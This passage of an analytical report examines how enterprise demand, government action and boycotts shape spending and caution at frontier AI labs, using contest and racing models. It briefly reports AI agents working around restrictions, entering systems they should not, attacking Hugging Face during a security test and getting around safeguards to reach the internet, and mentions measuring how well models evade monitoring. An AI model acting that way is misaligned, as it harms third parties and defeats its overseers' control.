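| First ruling | 26 March: blocked the designation and both orders | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
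| Main ruling | 27 August: mostly for Anthropic | 25 September: for the department, 2–1 |
| Next step | Government's appeal of the March ruling on hold in August | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October |

The California judge found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The department mainly argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but it did not answer Anthropic's evidence that the company could not access a model once the department had installed it.

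The D.C. Circuit majority found "ample support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a national-security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority said it was the Secretary's job to balance the risks of new technology, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic replied that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

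In late November the department could therefore keep Claude out of its own systems, including those its contractors run, but the wider ban on trading with Anthropic had no legal force. Even the California judge accepted that the department may choose its own AI supplier. The courts disagreed about what further action it could take against Anthropic beyond switching suppliers.

### What Anthropic lost

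Civilian agencies acted within days. The Treasury and the departments of State, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs moved to cut off Claude, and the agency that runs federal purchasing removed Anthropic's models from its AI platform. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it.

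The designation also posed a risk to companies that build on Claude. The design-software maker Figma warned investors that the designation could harm its sales to the government, because it had built AI features for federal agencies on Claude (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026)).

When Anthropic sued, it said "hundreds of millions of dollars" was at near-term risk, Fortune (2026) reported. It later told the California court that the full restrictions would remove 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic had good reason to estimate high because it was asking the court for urgent help. The court blocked the restrictions after four weeks, so nobody can check what the full ban would have cost.

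The lost contracts did not noticeably slow Anthropic's growth. Its revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, the first full quarter after the designation, and its run-rate kept rising in October, the month after it lost in Washington. The July 2025 agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, about 1% of Anthropic's run-rate at the end of 2025 and 0.15% of its annualized third-quarter revenue. Sales might have grown faster without the dispute, but the explanations offered for the third-quarter slowdown concern model quality, prices and the season.

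In April the Washington judges described the danger to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". They were right about revenue, although the California injunction did much to limit the harm. Anthropic's prospectus still warned that official actions and attitudes could reduce its revenue and damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

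Parts of the government soon wanted Anthropic's products again. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it offered for defensive cybersecurity, and the California order cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA began using it around that time. Hegseth had told Anthropic that other suppliers never raised such concerns. That was true for ordinary uses, but a buyer has less power when only one supplier has what it needs.

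The Pentagon failed to get Anthropic to drop the two limits, but it got its terms from a rival. Other labs could see that refusing those terms might bring a fight with the whole federal government. Buyers' conditions can therefore make a lab less cautious as well as more cautious.

### QuitGPT and its numbers

QuitGPT began before the Pentagon dispute. In early February 2026 its organisers asked people to cancel paid subscriptions, delete the app and switch to another chatbot, according to Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral*. They objected to the $12.5 million that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife each gave to a political group supporting Trump. They also objected to the immigration agency ICE using an OpenAI model to screen job applicants, as Analytics Insight reported.

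OpenAI's Pentagon deal gave the campaign a much larger audience. Demonstrators gathered outside the company's San Francisco headquarters on 3 March. Sam Altman said OpenAI had built "technical safeguards" into the contract to prevent abuse.

The organisers supplied most of the participation figures, and these count different things.

| When | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 17,000 | Sign-ups on the campaign's website |
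| 2 March | 1.5 million | Cancellations, social-media shares and registrations |
| Early March | 2.5 million | Pledges, shares and app-usage data |
| 17 June | 700,000 | Pledges to cancel ChatGPT |
| Later in 2026 | over 4 million | People said to have cancelled subscriptions |

The March figures come from *Campaign Urges Boycott of ChatGPT After Controversial Deal* (Roya News, 2026) and *Over 2.5m users boycott ChatGPT after OpenAI-Pentagon deal* (The Business Standard, a Bangladeshi newspaper). The June figure comes from *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (Everything-PR, 2026), and the last figure comes from a newsletter article, *Raving Against the Machine*.

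A commenter on *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explained why the campaign's totals could mislead. Its website let visitors tick several boxes, only one of which said that they had cancelled a subscription, and its counter appeared to include anyone who ticked any box. The June figure is the most useful because it covers only pledges to cancel, though it does not show how many people went on to do so. The claim of four million is hard to reconcile with the June figure.

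Either number of cancellations would have been a small loss for OpenAI. If 700,000 people had each cancelled a $20 monthly subscription for a year, OpenAI would have lost $168 million, or 0.5% of the revenue it expects in 2026. Four million cancellations would have cost it $960 million, or 2.7%.

Ordinary turnover is far larger than the losses from a boycott. *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026) summarises a working paper by Mark Egan and colleagues that used American card payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI up to April 2026. Across the four companies, 20% to 45% of paying consumers were still subscribed a year later. If that held for ChatGPT's more than 100 million subscribers worldwide, 55 million to 80 million of them would leave within a year without any boycott, or about 5 million to 7 million a month. A campaign that removed 700,000 subscribers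 over four months would be hard to notice against that turnover.

Free users who left may even have saved OpenAI money on inference compute. The forum commenter suggested that such departures could hurt OpenAI mainly by worrying its investors. In June the campaign published a new statement aimed at those investors, after reports that OpenAI had confidentially filed to go public, according to Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*.

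OpenAI's total revenue shows no sign of a boycott. It kept growing until the stall in October, seven months after the campaign's peak.

### Where the customers went

Euronews (2026) reported that the campaign recommended smaller, privacy-focused assistants such as Confer, Alpine and Lumo, as well as Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, and strongly advised against Grok. A subscriber who switched to Claude or Gemini was still paying a frontier lab.

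Many people did start paying for Claude that spring. Claude overtook ChatGPT as the most popular free app in Apple's American store on 28 February, the journalist Barbara Booth reported. Indagari, which analyses the card payments of about 28 million Americans, found record numbers of paying Claude subscribers in March (PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Sees Surge in Subscriptions*). By June the number of paying subscribers had grown about 75% since January, according to The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026).

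These figures do not show how many of the new subscribers were boycotting OpenAI. The New Consumer (2026) noted that data from Consumer Edge, another card-tracking firm, put the start of Claude's rise around the end of 2025, before both QuitGPT and the Pentagon dispute. Egan and colleagues found that switching increased around major model releases and that payments to Anthropic grew rapidly after one of them. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic’s Claude is gaining on ChatGPT among paying consumers* (2026) describes a spike in March after Anthropic's refusal, followed by continued gains. The dispute probably brought forward or added to growth that better models had already started.

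The gain also brought Anthropic little revenue compared with its business sales. Subscriptions, including those that businesses buy, make up only about a fifth of its revenue.

**Business customers.** Press coverage of QuitGPT describes individual users. No large company is publicly known to have ended an OpenAI contract in support of the boycott, or over the incidents later in 2026 in which the labs' agents worked around restrictions or entered systems they should not have. OpenAI's business sales doubled in the third quarter, so new spending far exceeded any business it lost over its agents' behaviour. Some customers may have left without saying why, because companies rarely explain a change of supplier in public. Anthropic disclosed similar incidents, which gave customers less reason to think that switching between the two would solve the problem.

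The clearest case of a buyer changing suppliers over policy is still the partner that stopped using Claude for its Food and Drug Administration contract. It switched because the government had forbidden agencies to use Claude, not because it objected to Anthropic's conduct.

### What older boycotts did to sales

Economists have had the same difficulty separating boycotts from other changes in demand. In 2003 American commentators called for a boycott of French wine because France opposed the invasion of Iraq. Chavis and Leslie (2009), in *Consumer Boycotts*, compared sales of French and other wines and estimated that the boycott cut French wine sales by 26% at its peak and 13% over six months. Ashenfelter, Ciccarella and Shatz (2007), in *French Wine and the U.S. Boycott of 2003*, found no effect after accounting for a long decline in French wine sales and their usual winter holiday peak.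 Claude's rise is hard to explain for the same reason, because it also began before the event that people credit for it.

A political boycott can also attract buyers. In 2020 the head of the food company Goya praised President Trump, and opponents called for a boycott. Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu (2023), in *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism*, found that Goya's sales rose 22% as supporters bought its products, but the increase disappeared within three weeks. Claude's jump in the app rankings looks similar, but its paying customers stayed or kept arriving, which fits the view that the product was improving.

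Some boycotts get companies to change. *Consumer Boycotts in the United States, 1970–1980* (Friedman, 1985) studied 90 campaigns and judged about a quarter of them at least partly successful. *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) found that companies were more likely to concede when a boycott drew heavy media coverage and when their reputation had already been declining. QuitGPT drew heavy coverage in March but has struggled to keep it.

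### Divestment, stigma and politics

Divestment campaigns ask investors to sell a company's shares. If enough of them sell, the price falls and the company raises less money when it issues new shares, so its cost of capital rises. The usual objection is that other investors buy the shares as soon as they become slightly cheap. Berk and van Binsbergen modelled this in *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021) and concluded that the effect on the cost of capital was too small to change companies' investment decisions.

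The campaign against apartheid is the best-known test. *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets* (Teoh, Welch and Wazzan, 1999) found that pressure from shareholders and legislators had little effect on the share prices of companies with operations in South Africa, or on South African markets.

Evidence from industries that many investors have avoided for decades is less discouraging. Hong and Kacperczyk (2009), in *The Price of Sin*, found that pension funds and similar institutions held fewer shares in alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies, and that these shares returned roughly 3 percentage points more a year than comparable ones. A higher return for investors means a higher cost of capital for the company. Part of the extra return may compensate investors for the risk of lawsuits, which tobacco companies in particular faced. If lenders demanded the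 same premium on Anthropic's $63 billion chip loan, the loan would cost about $1.9 billion more a year.

Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury (2013) argued in *Stranded Assets and the Fossil Fuel Divestment Campaign* that the stigma of divestment matters more than the money withdrawn. Staff, suppliers and politicians may become wary of a stigmatised company, and the paper found that restrictive laws followed almost every campaign it reviewed. In the South African case, Congress imposed sanctions in 1986, over President Reagan's veto, after about two decades of campaigning. On this view, the subscriptions OpenAI lost are a poor measure of QuitGPT's influence, which would appear in legislation or in OpenAI's ability to recruit and raise money.

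The stigma argument is hard to test. Campaigners tend to choose industries that are already politically vulnerable, so the laws might have passed anyway, and researchers are more likely to study famous campaigns. Berk and van Binsbergen recommend that investors keep their shares and use their votes instead. That would do little at Anthropic, where the co-founders can outvote everyone else on most matters.

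Hegseth's order was also an attempt to stigmatise a company, backed by far more power than any consumer campaign has. It frightened contractors and government agencies, which depend on the administration, but consumers bought more Claude subscriptions. QuitGPT faces a similar split among buyers, because many people who approve of OpenAI's work with the military will see no reason to leave.

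## How competition for business customers shapes the race

Revenue from business customers could drive the race between labs in two ways. It could pay for compute that a lab wants for other reasons, or the prospect of earning it could be why the lab wants the compute. A lab that lost its customers but had other funds would keep up the same pace in the first case, but would have less reason to train its next model in the second.

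### Who depends on business buyers

| Case | Main source of money | Cash cushion | Exposure to business buyers | Response to a shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Business sales | $131.9 billion in September 2026, before its flotation | About three-quarters to four-fifths of revenue | Raised compute spending 77% in the quarter when revenue growth slowed to 47% |
| Owners of the chips Anthropic leases | Loans | Broadcom's backstops, up to about $72 billion | Nearly total, through Anthropic's rent | No shortfall so far |
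| OpenAI | Subscriptions, business sales and investors | More than $100 billion in September 2026 | About half of revenue | No large spending cuts by early December; a smaller funding round |
| Amazon, as a cloud provider | Cloud and retail profits, loans | $104.7 billion in March 2026 | Labs' contracts make up as much as 43% of its cloud backlog | Borrowed when construction outran its cash |
| Alphabet | Advertising | About $121 billion of yearly profit from Search and YouTube (2024) | Small, through Google Cloud | Borrowed and sold shares to keep building |
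| Meta | Advertising | $69 billion of yearly operating profit (2024) | Almost none | Laid off 11,000 people after advertising weakened in 2022 |
| SpaceX | Starlink, chip rent, loans and share sales | Thin: $2.8 billion of operating profit in the third quarter | A quarter of revenue, through Anthropic's rent | No shortfall so far |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax | Investors | Whatever they last raised | Small until 2026 | Moonshot and Z.ai expect delays for lack of chips, not customers |

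The other two cases concern buyers rather than developers. Some companies capped their AI bills, and some customers left for policy reasons, but neither group visibly reduced the labs' combined sales.

Meta and Alphabet show that a company can join the race without many business customers. But no company in the table has lost a large share of its business sales, so the last column mostly records how companies reacted to slower growth or a shortage of cash. Better evidence on whether business customers cause labs to race comes from what labs did when a rival's new model began to take their sales.

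### How fast spending follows a new model

Customers move fastest on the OpenRouter marketplace. 虎嗅网 gives estimates of the share of spending there that went to three models released in the autumn of 2026.

| Model | Released | Share of spending on OpenRouter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 23.9%, 16 days after release |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 33.4% at its peak, in the fourth week |
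| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 5.9%, 16 days after release |

No lab kept its lead for long. From January to June, Anthropic's models handled more than half of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined tokens, according to 机器之心's *Astra两周抢走13%份额，Anthropic或提前发新模型* (2026). OpenAI's share reached about 65% in the first week of September. Anthropic then won back much of the spending with Opus 5.5. On 30 November, Google's models took in more money on OpenRouter than Anthropic's for the first time in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026).

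Buyers weighed price as well as capability. GPT-6 Astra tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on a general test of ability but cost 40% as much per task. Opus 5.5 came close to Fable 5.1 on most tasks, also at 40% of its price. Earlier in the summer, Anthropic's expensive Fable 5 had stuck at a share of about 11% because many customers thought the cheaper Opus 5 was good enough. A lab therefore gains the most by releasing a model that nearly matches the best one at a much lower price.

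Many developers had already switched from the frontier labs' models to open-weight models for simpler work. Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reported figures from Vercel, a web-hosting company that also routes developers' requests to AI models. In August, open-weight models handled 56% of the tokens on its service, and the average price per token fell by 23.2%.

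There is less evidence on ordinary companies. IT之家's *消息称Anthropic拟于IPO前推出新AI模型，应对GPT-6 Astra竞争压力* (2026) cites a Ramp estimate that Astra took about 13% of business AI spending within about two weeks of its release, compared with 8% for Claude Fable. 机器之心 attributes the same numbers to OpenRouter, but Ramp is the likelier source because 13% is far below the 23.9% estimated for Astra on OpenRouter at about the same time. If the numbers are Ramp's, companies were also quick to try the new model, though they moved a smaller share of their spending to it than OpenRouter's developers did.

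Larger firms seem to switch more slowly, since most of the firms Demirer and colleagues studied that had several models relied almost entirely on one. But that data predates the boom in coding agents. In the third quarter of 2026, companies paid an average of less than $75 a month for each Claude Enterprise user who did not use Claude Code, and about 20 times as much for the top 5% of those who did. A company can therefore move a large part of its AI spending to another provider by changing the tools a few engineers use.

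### What Anthropic and OpenAI did in September

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September and cut the price of reading cached text by 75%. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. Within a week, three people told Reuters that Anthropic was considering releasing a new model before its IPO to counter OpenAI's momentum, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September.

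IT之家 reported that some investors were reconsidering Anthropic's position as the leading supplier to businesses. People inside the company were debating how to balance spending on new models against raising profits, and were also assessing the next model's safety.

This is the best direct evidence that competition for business customers changes what a lab does, but it rests on unnamed sources and concerns a model's release rather than its training. Developing a frontier model takes months, so Anthropic must have done most of the work on Opus 5.5 before Astra appeared. Astra's success could have changed the release date and the price, but not the decision to train the model.

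A few days later, on 28 September, OpenAI instead held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI was worried about unauthorised behaviour. It delayed the release even though a strong new rival had appeared six days earlier, so commercial pressure does not always speed up a release.

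### A simple model of the contest

Economists often describe this kind of rivalry with a contest model, which Tullock (1980) set out in *Efficient Rent Seeking*. Suppose *n* labs compete for a prize worth *V*. Each lab chooses how much compute to buy, *x*, at a cost of *c* per unit, and its chance of winning equals its share of all the compute that the labs buy. For lab *i*:

> expected profit = V × xᵢ ÷ (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) − c × xᵢ

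A lab keeps buying until one more unit adds no more to its expected winnings than it costs. If all the labs are alike, this happens when V(n−1) ÷ (n²x) = c, so each lab buys:

> x = V(n−1) ÷ (n²c)

With four labs, a prize of 100 and a cost of 1, each lab spends 18.75 and together they spend 75. Each has a one-in-four chance of winning, which is worth 25, so it expects a profit of 6.25. If the prize halves to 50, each lab spends 9.375 and the total falls to 37.5, even though the model assumes that every lab could afford to continue.

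Business sales are only part of the prize. Labs also compete for advertising revenue, government support, and AI that can automate their own research, which would help a lab in all its other markets. In an invented example, a prize of 100 might consist of 50 from business sales, 20 from advertising, 10 from state backing and 20 from automated research, so half of it would come from outside business sales.

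| Four labs unless stated | Prize | Spending per lab | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 18.75 | 75 |
| Business sales halve | 75 | 14.06 | 56.25 |
| Business sales disappear | 50 | 9.375 | 37.5 |
| One lab leaves, prize unchanged | 100 | 22.2 | 66.7 |

If business sales fund half of total spending, halving those sales lowers the total by a quarter. If they funded only a fifth, losing all of them would lower it by a fifth.

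The parts of the prize are linked. Automating research is valuable to a lab partly because it would produce better models that the lab could later sell to businesses. A permanent collapse in business demand would therefore shrink the rest of the prize too, while a one-year boycott might leave most of it intact.

The size of the prize may also depend on the race. You and Bye ask whether revenue grows because existing models spread to more users or because each new level of ability opens its own market. If new abilities create new markets, the labs' spending enlarges the prize, which gives them reason to spend more than the formula implies.

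The model also leaves out financing. Alphabet can keep buying compute until more is no longer worthwhile, but an independent lab may run out of willing lenders first. Business sales therefore help OpenAI and Anthropic both by enlarging the prize and by making outsiders more willing to fund their part in the race.

### How rivalry reduces caution

Labs can also compete by taking less care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models this with teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Taking care slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster.

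A team's payoff is 1 if it wins without a disaster and 0 if any team causes one. If a rival wins safely, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much the team minds losing. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

If the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses:

> s = μ ÷ (n × e), up to a maximum of 1

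If they all know everyone's capability, the most capable team wins and chooses:

> s = its lead over the second team ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

The leader cannot be more careful than this, because the second team would then gain by cutting its own safety enough to overtake.

With μ and *e* both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is as follows.

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any capability | Everybody knows every capability |
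|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% on average |
| 4 | 75% | 80% on average |

More teams, closer teams and better information about rivals all increase the danger in this example. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that extra teams do the most harm when taking risks matters more than skill. If hostility between teams (*e*) falls from 1 to 0.5, two teams that know nothing about each other's capability choose full safety, which removes the risk.

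Competition for business customers could raise *e*, which measures how much worse off a lab is if a rival wins the race, because a lab that falls behind loses sales and investors as well as prestige. It also makes rivals' progress easier to see, because customers publish comparisons of new models within days of their release.

Frontier labs also have short leads. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic is racing to build a lead that it can later use for safety research, but that this lead will probably be less than a month. If that is right, the model implies that even a well-meaning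 leader could be only slightly more cautious without falling behind.

Later papers qualify these results. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) found that rivals who discover they are close compete harder and take more risks, but rivals who discover a large gap may relax. *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) found that the length of the race matters, and that each developer's interests conflict with society's only under some conditions.

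The business market differs from the race in the original model, which has one winner and one finish line. A lab that loses customers in September can win them back in October, so one cautious delay hurts it less than it would in the model. The model fits better if labs expect that whichever company automates AI research first will gain a permanent lead.

### What the labs say about slowing down

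According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's S-1 presents "closing the loop" as the core of its business plan and warns that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. The term means recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. The warning may be exaggerated, since companies list many dangers in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, but it still gives commercial competition as a reason to automate research.

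Anthropic has also consistently said it will not slow down alone. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 the company supported a pause only if several well-resourced labs in several countries stopped under the same conditions. It made this proposal days after confidentially filing to go public. Buntz quotes its president, Daniela Amodei, saying that companies advancing the frontier "are just going to need access to capital".

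In September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. He proposed three steps:

1. Outside evaluators get access to each lab much like its employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress.
3. Governments seek agreements with authoritarian countries.

The only commitment Anthropic made on its own concerns evaluators. Amodei said that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support, probably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Mowshowitz also reads the S-1 as making everything beyond the evaluators depend on the rest of the industry.

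The contest model partly supports this reluctance. If one of four labs left the race, the other three would each raise their spending from 18.75 to 22.2, and total spending would fall by only 11%. But a lab has other reasons to prefer joint limits, since they also bind its competitors. 机器之心 suggests that Anthropic may favour a slowdown only while it is ahead, and notes that the company was considering a new release a week after calling for restraint.

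OpenAI has made similar appeals, and Elon Musk publicly supported Amodei's essay. Sam Altman told staff in early September that he was open to a voluntary pause with rival labs, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman argued for shared standards and limits on how far AI should surpass people, but also wrote that "competition drives progress" and helps prevent a concentration of power. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said a few days later that the company seeks revenue in order to develop AI further. If so, revenue is mainly a way to fund development, and OpenAI would want to continue for as long as someone else paid.

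OpenAI and Anthropic have both accepted delays in training. OpenAI paused training in September after one of its models got around security safeguards to reach the internet. Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using a frontier-advancing model to help develop its successors, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Amodei called the postponement proactive and said no incident had caused it.

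A lab can choose to slow down by weeks while its rivals continue. Anthropic announced its six-week delay 11 days after its flotation had brought in a large amount of cash, which made the delay easier to afford. The delay is also short compared with the several years of compute Anthropic has already ordered.

Jakub Pachocki and Jared Kaplan, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic, have begun to look for a common measure of how fast AI is advancing. Both published charts of how their models' pre-training error had fallen over time, 虎嗅网 reported. Kaplan proposed also tracking models' overall ability, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up its own development. Labs would need some measure like this to tell whether their rivals were keeping to a limit on the pace of development.

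### Research agents on the same chips

Labs now use their own models for much of their research. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the new code in Anthropic's codebase, according to the company. Its engineers were producing eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, though Anthropic said this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain.

This work counts as R&D compute, but it involves running finished models, as customers do, so it competes with them for the same chips.

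OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI agents a day at list prices, and one in ten used more than $7,000. The agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every eight-hour day of human work. In October, the median was $2,400 and the top tenth used more than $23,000, according to 虎嗅网.

A rough calculation suggests that researchers still use much less than customers do. If half of the researchers used at least $2,400 of tokens a day and a tenth used at least $23,000, the average was at least $3,260. If OpenAI has 1,000 researchers who each work 250 days a year, they would use at least $0.8 billion of tokens a year, or about 3% of what OpenAI's business customers were paying in the autumn. But researchers' median use roughly quadrupled in two months. Two more quadruplings would take their total use to about half of those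 business sales.

OpenAI ran short of compute in September and stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for Astra was straining its capacity, Siddiqui reported. Its researchers' use of agents was also rising quickly. Internal use may have crowded out customers, but nobody has shown that OpenAI turned subscribers away to keep chips for research.

On 7 August, OpenAI began requiring its researchers to use the Astra model only in more secure environments. Over the following week, it measured a 59.2% fall in the chips allocated to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on Astra-class models. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of that fall. These figures imply that Astra-class work had used about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

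This evidence comes from one company over one week and excludes the chips that serve customers. Still, it supports the view that if a lab lost customers, its researchers would use much of the freed capacity. It also means that pausing the training of one model may not reduce the total compute a lab uses. Anthropic could use the chips reserved for its postponed run for safety work, or for experiments that make the following model more capable.

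### The case that customers restrain the labs

Paying customers may also make labs more careful. A business that lets an agent edit its software or handle its accounts wants the agent to follow instructions and stop when told. The analyst Harrison Rolfes makes a version of this argument in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, where he says Anthropic has to keep customers' trust in its accuracy and become so embedded in their work that switching is almost impossible.

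*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues more generally that market demand, legal liability and regulation all give companies reasons to build safe products, but that competition can still lead them to invest too little in safety. A lab that delays a product to prevent harm to outsiders bears the whole cost of the delay but gains only part of the benefit.

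In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) believes that market forces can improve the whole industry. He tells new employees to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He says customers sometimes have a similar effect, but he gives no examples of this, and his evidence is his own experience of recruiting. He also admits that the approach works best for the leading company, and that leading speeds up the field.

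If customers became hard to win over, competition between labs would weaken. In one version of the model, a lab's chance of winning depends on its spending x raised to a power *r*. At *r* = 0.5, extra compute sways fewer customers, and four labs competing for a prize of 100 would spend 37.5 in total instead of 75. But labs have to win those customers first, and Rolfes says Anthropic must do so quickly. The prospect of loyal customers could make the race more intense for a few years before it eases.

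OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra fits the argument that buyers want reliable models. An agent that ignores limits on its authority is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. The cool reception of GPT-6.2 shows that buyers respond badly to a model they find hard to work with, whatever its test scores.

Customers have reacted much less to harm that fell on others. OpenAI's business sales kept growing after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test in July 2026. Businesses using ChatGPT had little reason to think their own work was at risk, because the victim was a third party and the agents were being tested. Buyers can judge whether an agent does their work properly, but they see almost nothing of how a lab trains its next model or tests it before release.

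## What a cut in business demand would do to frontier training

No frontier lab has yet lost a large share of its business sales, so the effect on training can only be estimated. It depends on how much of the lost revenue other buyers replace, how much of the rest the lab would have spent on research, and how much compute the lab must pay for anyway.

### How much other buyers make up

When some companies buy less, sellers have capacity to spare, prices tend to fall, and other companies buy more. The part of the cut that they make up is the offset. Its size depends on the elasticity of demand, εD, and the elasticity of supply, εS, which is the percentage by which sellers expand capacity when the price rises by 1%:

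> share of a cut that lowers total usage = εS ÷ (εS + |εD|)

If companies that account for 10% of usage stop buying, the price falls until supply and demand match. Each 1% off the price removes εS percent of supply and adds |εD| percent of demand, so the price has to fall by 10 ÷ (εS + |εD|) percent. If εS is 0.5 and |εD| is 0.7, the price falls 8.3%. Sellers withdraw about 4.2% of capacity, and other buyers take up the remaining 5.8%. If supply is fixed, εS is zero and total usage does not fall.

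Supply responds slowly. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a data centre takes one to two years to build and a new chip factory four to five. The supply figures in the table are guesses based on these build times, and the demand figure, 0.7, is Zhang and colleagues' estimate.

| Time after a 10% cut | Supply elasticity (assumed) | Share of the cut that lowers usage | Fall in sellers' revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
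| One quarter | 0 | 0% | 14% |
| One year | 0.5 | 42% | 12.5% |
| Three years or more | 2 | 74% | 11% |

The last column matters more to a lab than the one before it. Revenue falls by more than 10% whenever |εD| is below 1, because the lower price also applies to the remaining buyers. At exactly 1, revenue falls by the size of the cut, however sellers respond. Most estimates for AI models are below 1, although *State of AI* notes that hobbyists and some developers are very sensitive to cost.

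Labs rarely adjust prices this smoothly, however. Zhang and colleagues found that the list prices of closed models changed in only 4.8% of the months they observed. If prices stay fixed, the effect on a lab's revenue depends on whether other customers are waiting for capacity. A lab that is rationing, as Anthropic was in spring 2026, can sell the freed capacity to them and lose little revenue. By early December there may have been no customers waiting, since The Information was reporting unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. For 2027 it is safer to assume that the labs' revenue falls by the full amount of the cut.

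### From lost sales to lost research

Pass-through is the change in frontier R&D compute caused by a one-dollar change in enterprise spending. A lab that loses a dollar of sales loses the gross margin on it. It may also raise less outside capital, because investors value it on its sales. It then has to decide how much of the loss to take out of R&D compute:

> pass-through = (gross margin + capital not raised) × share of the loss taken from R&D compute

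Anthropic's accounts give rough values for all three.

- **Gross margin: about 80 cents.** If R&D took 60% to 73% of third-quarter compute, serving customers cost 16% to 23% of revenue.
- **Capital not raised: up to 90 cents a year.** Anthropic floated at about 18 times its October run-rate. If it sold 5% of itself every year at that multiple, each dollar of annual sales would bring in about 90 cents of new capital.
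- **Share taken from R&D compute: about 60%.** That is R&D compute's share of Anthropic's costs after serving customers, leaving out pay in shares and donations. It uses the adjusted operating profit of $2.463 billion in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

| Case | Gross margin | Capital not raised | Share taken from R&D compute | Pass-through |
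|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab protects research | $0.80 | 0 | 30% (assumed) | $0.24 |
| Lab cuts everything in proportion | $0.80 | 0 | 60% | $0.48 |
| Same, and it raises less capital | $0.80 | $0.90 | 60% | $1.02 |

A lab has a strong reason to protect research. Zhang and colleagues found that a frontier model's share of revenue on the OpenRouter marketplace halves within twelve weeks and falls by 96% in a year. About four-fifths of the lost share goes to newer models from rival labs. A lab that stopped releasing models would therefore lose market share quickly, but its income might hold up. The market grew about twelvefold over a typical model's first year, so the median frontier model still on sale a year later earned about as many dollars as before.

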